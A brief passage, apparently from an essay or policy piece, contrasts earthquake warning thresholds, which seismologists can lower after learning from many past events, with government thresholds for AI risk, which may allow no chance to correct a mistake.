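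Seismologists also have far more past events to learn from. The 2018 study used 48,841 recordings from 1,875 earthquakes to check when strong shaking arrives. Seismologists know roughly how often earthquakes of each size occur, and placing sensors near a fault doesn't change how it behaves. They can lower a threshold that proves too high before the next earthquake, but a government that sets its AI threshold too high might not get a chance to correct it.
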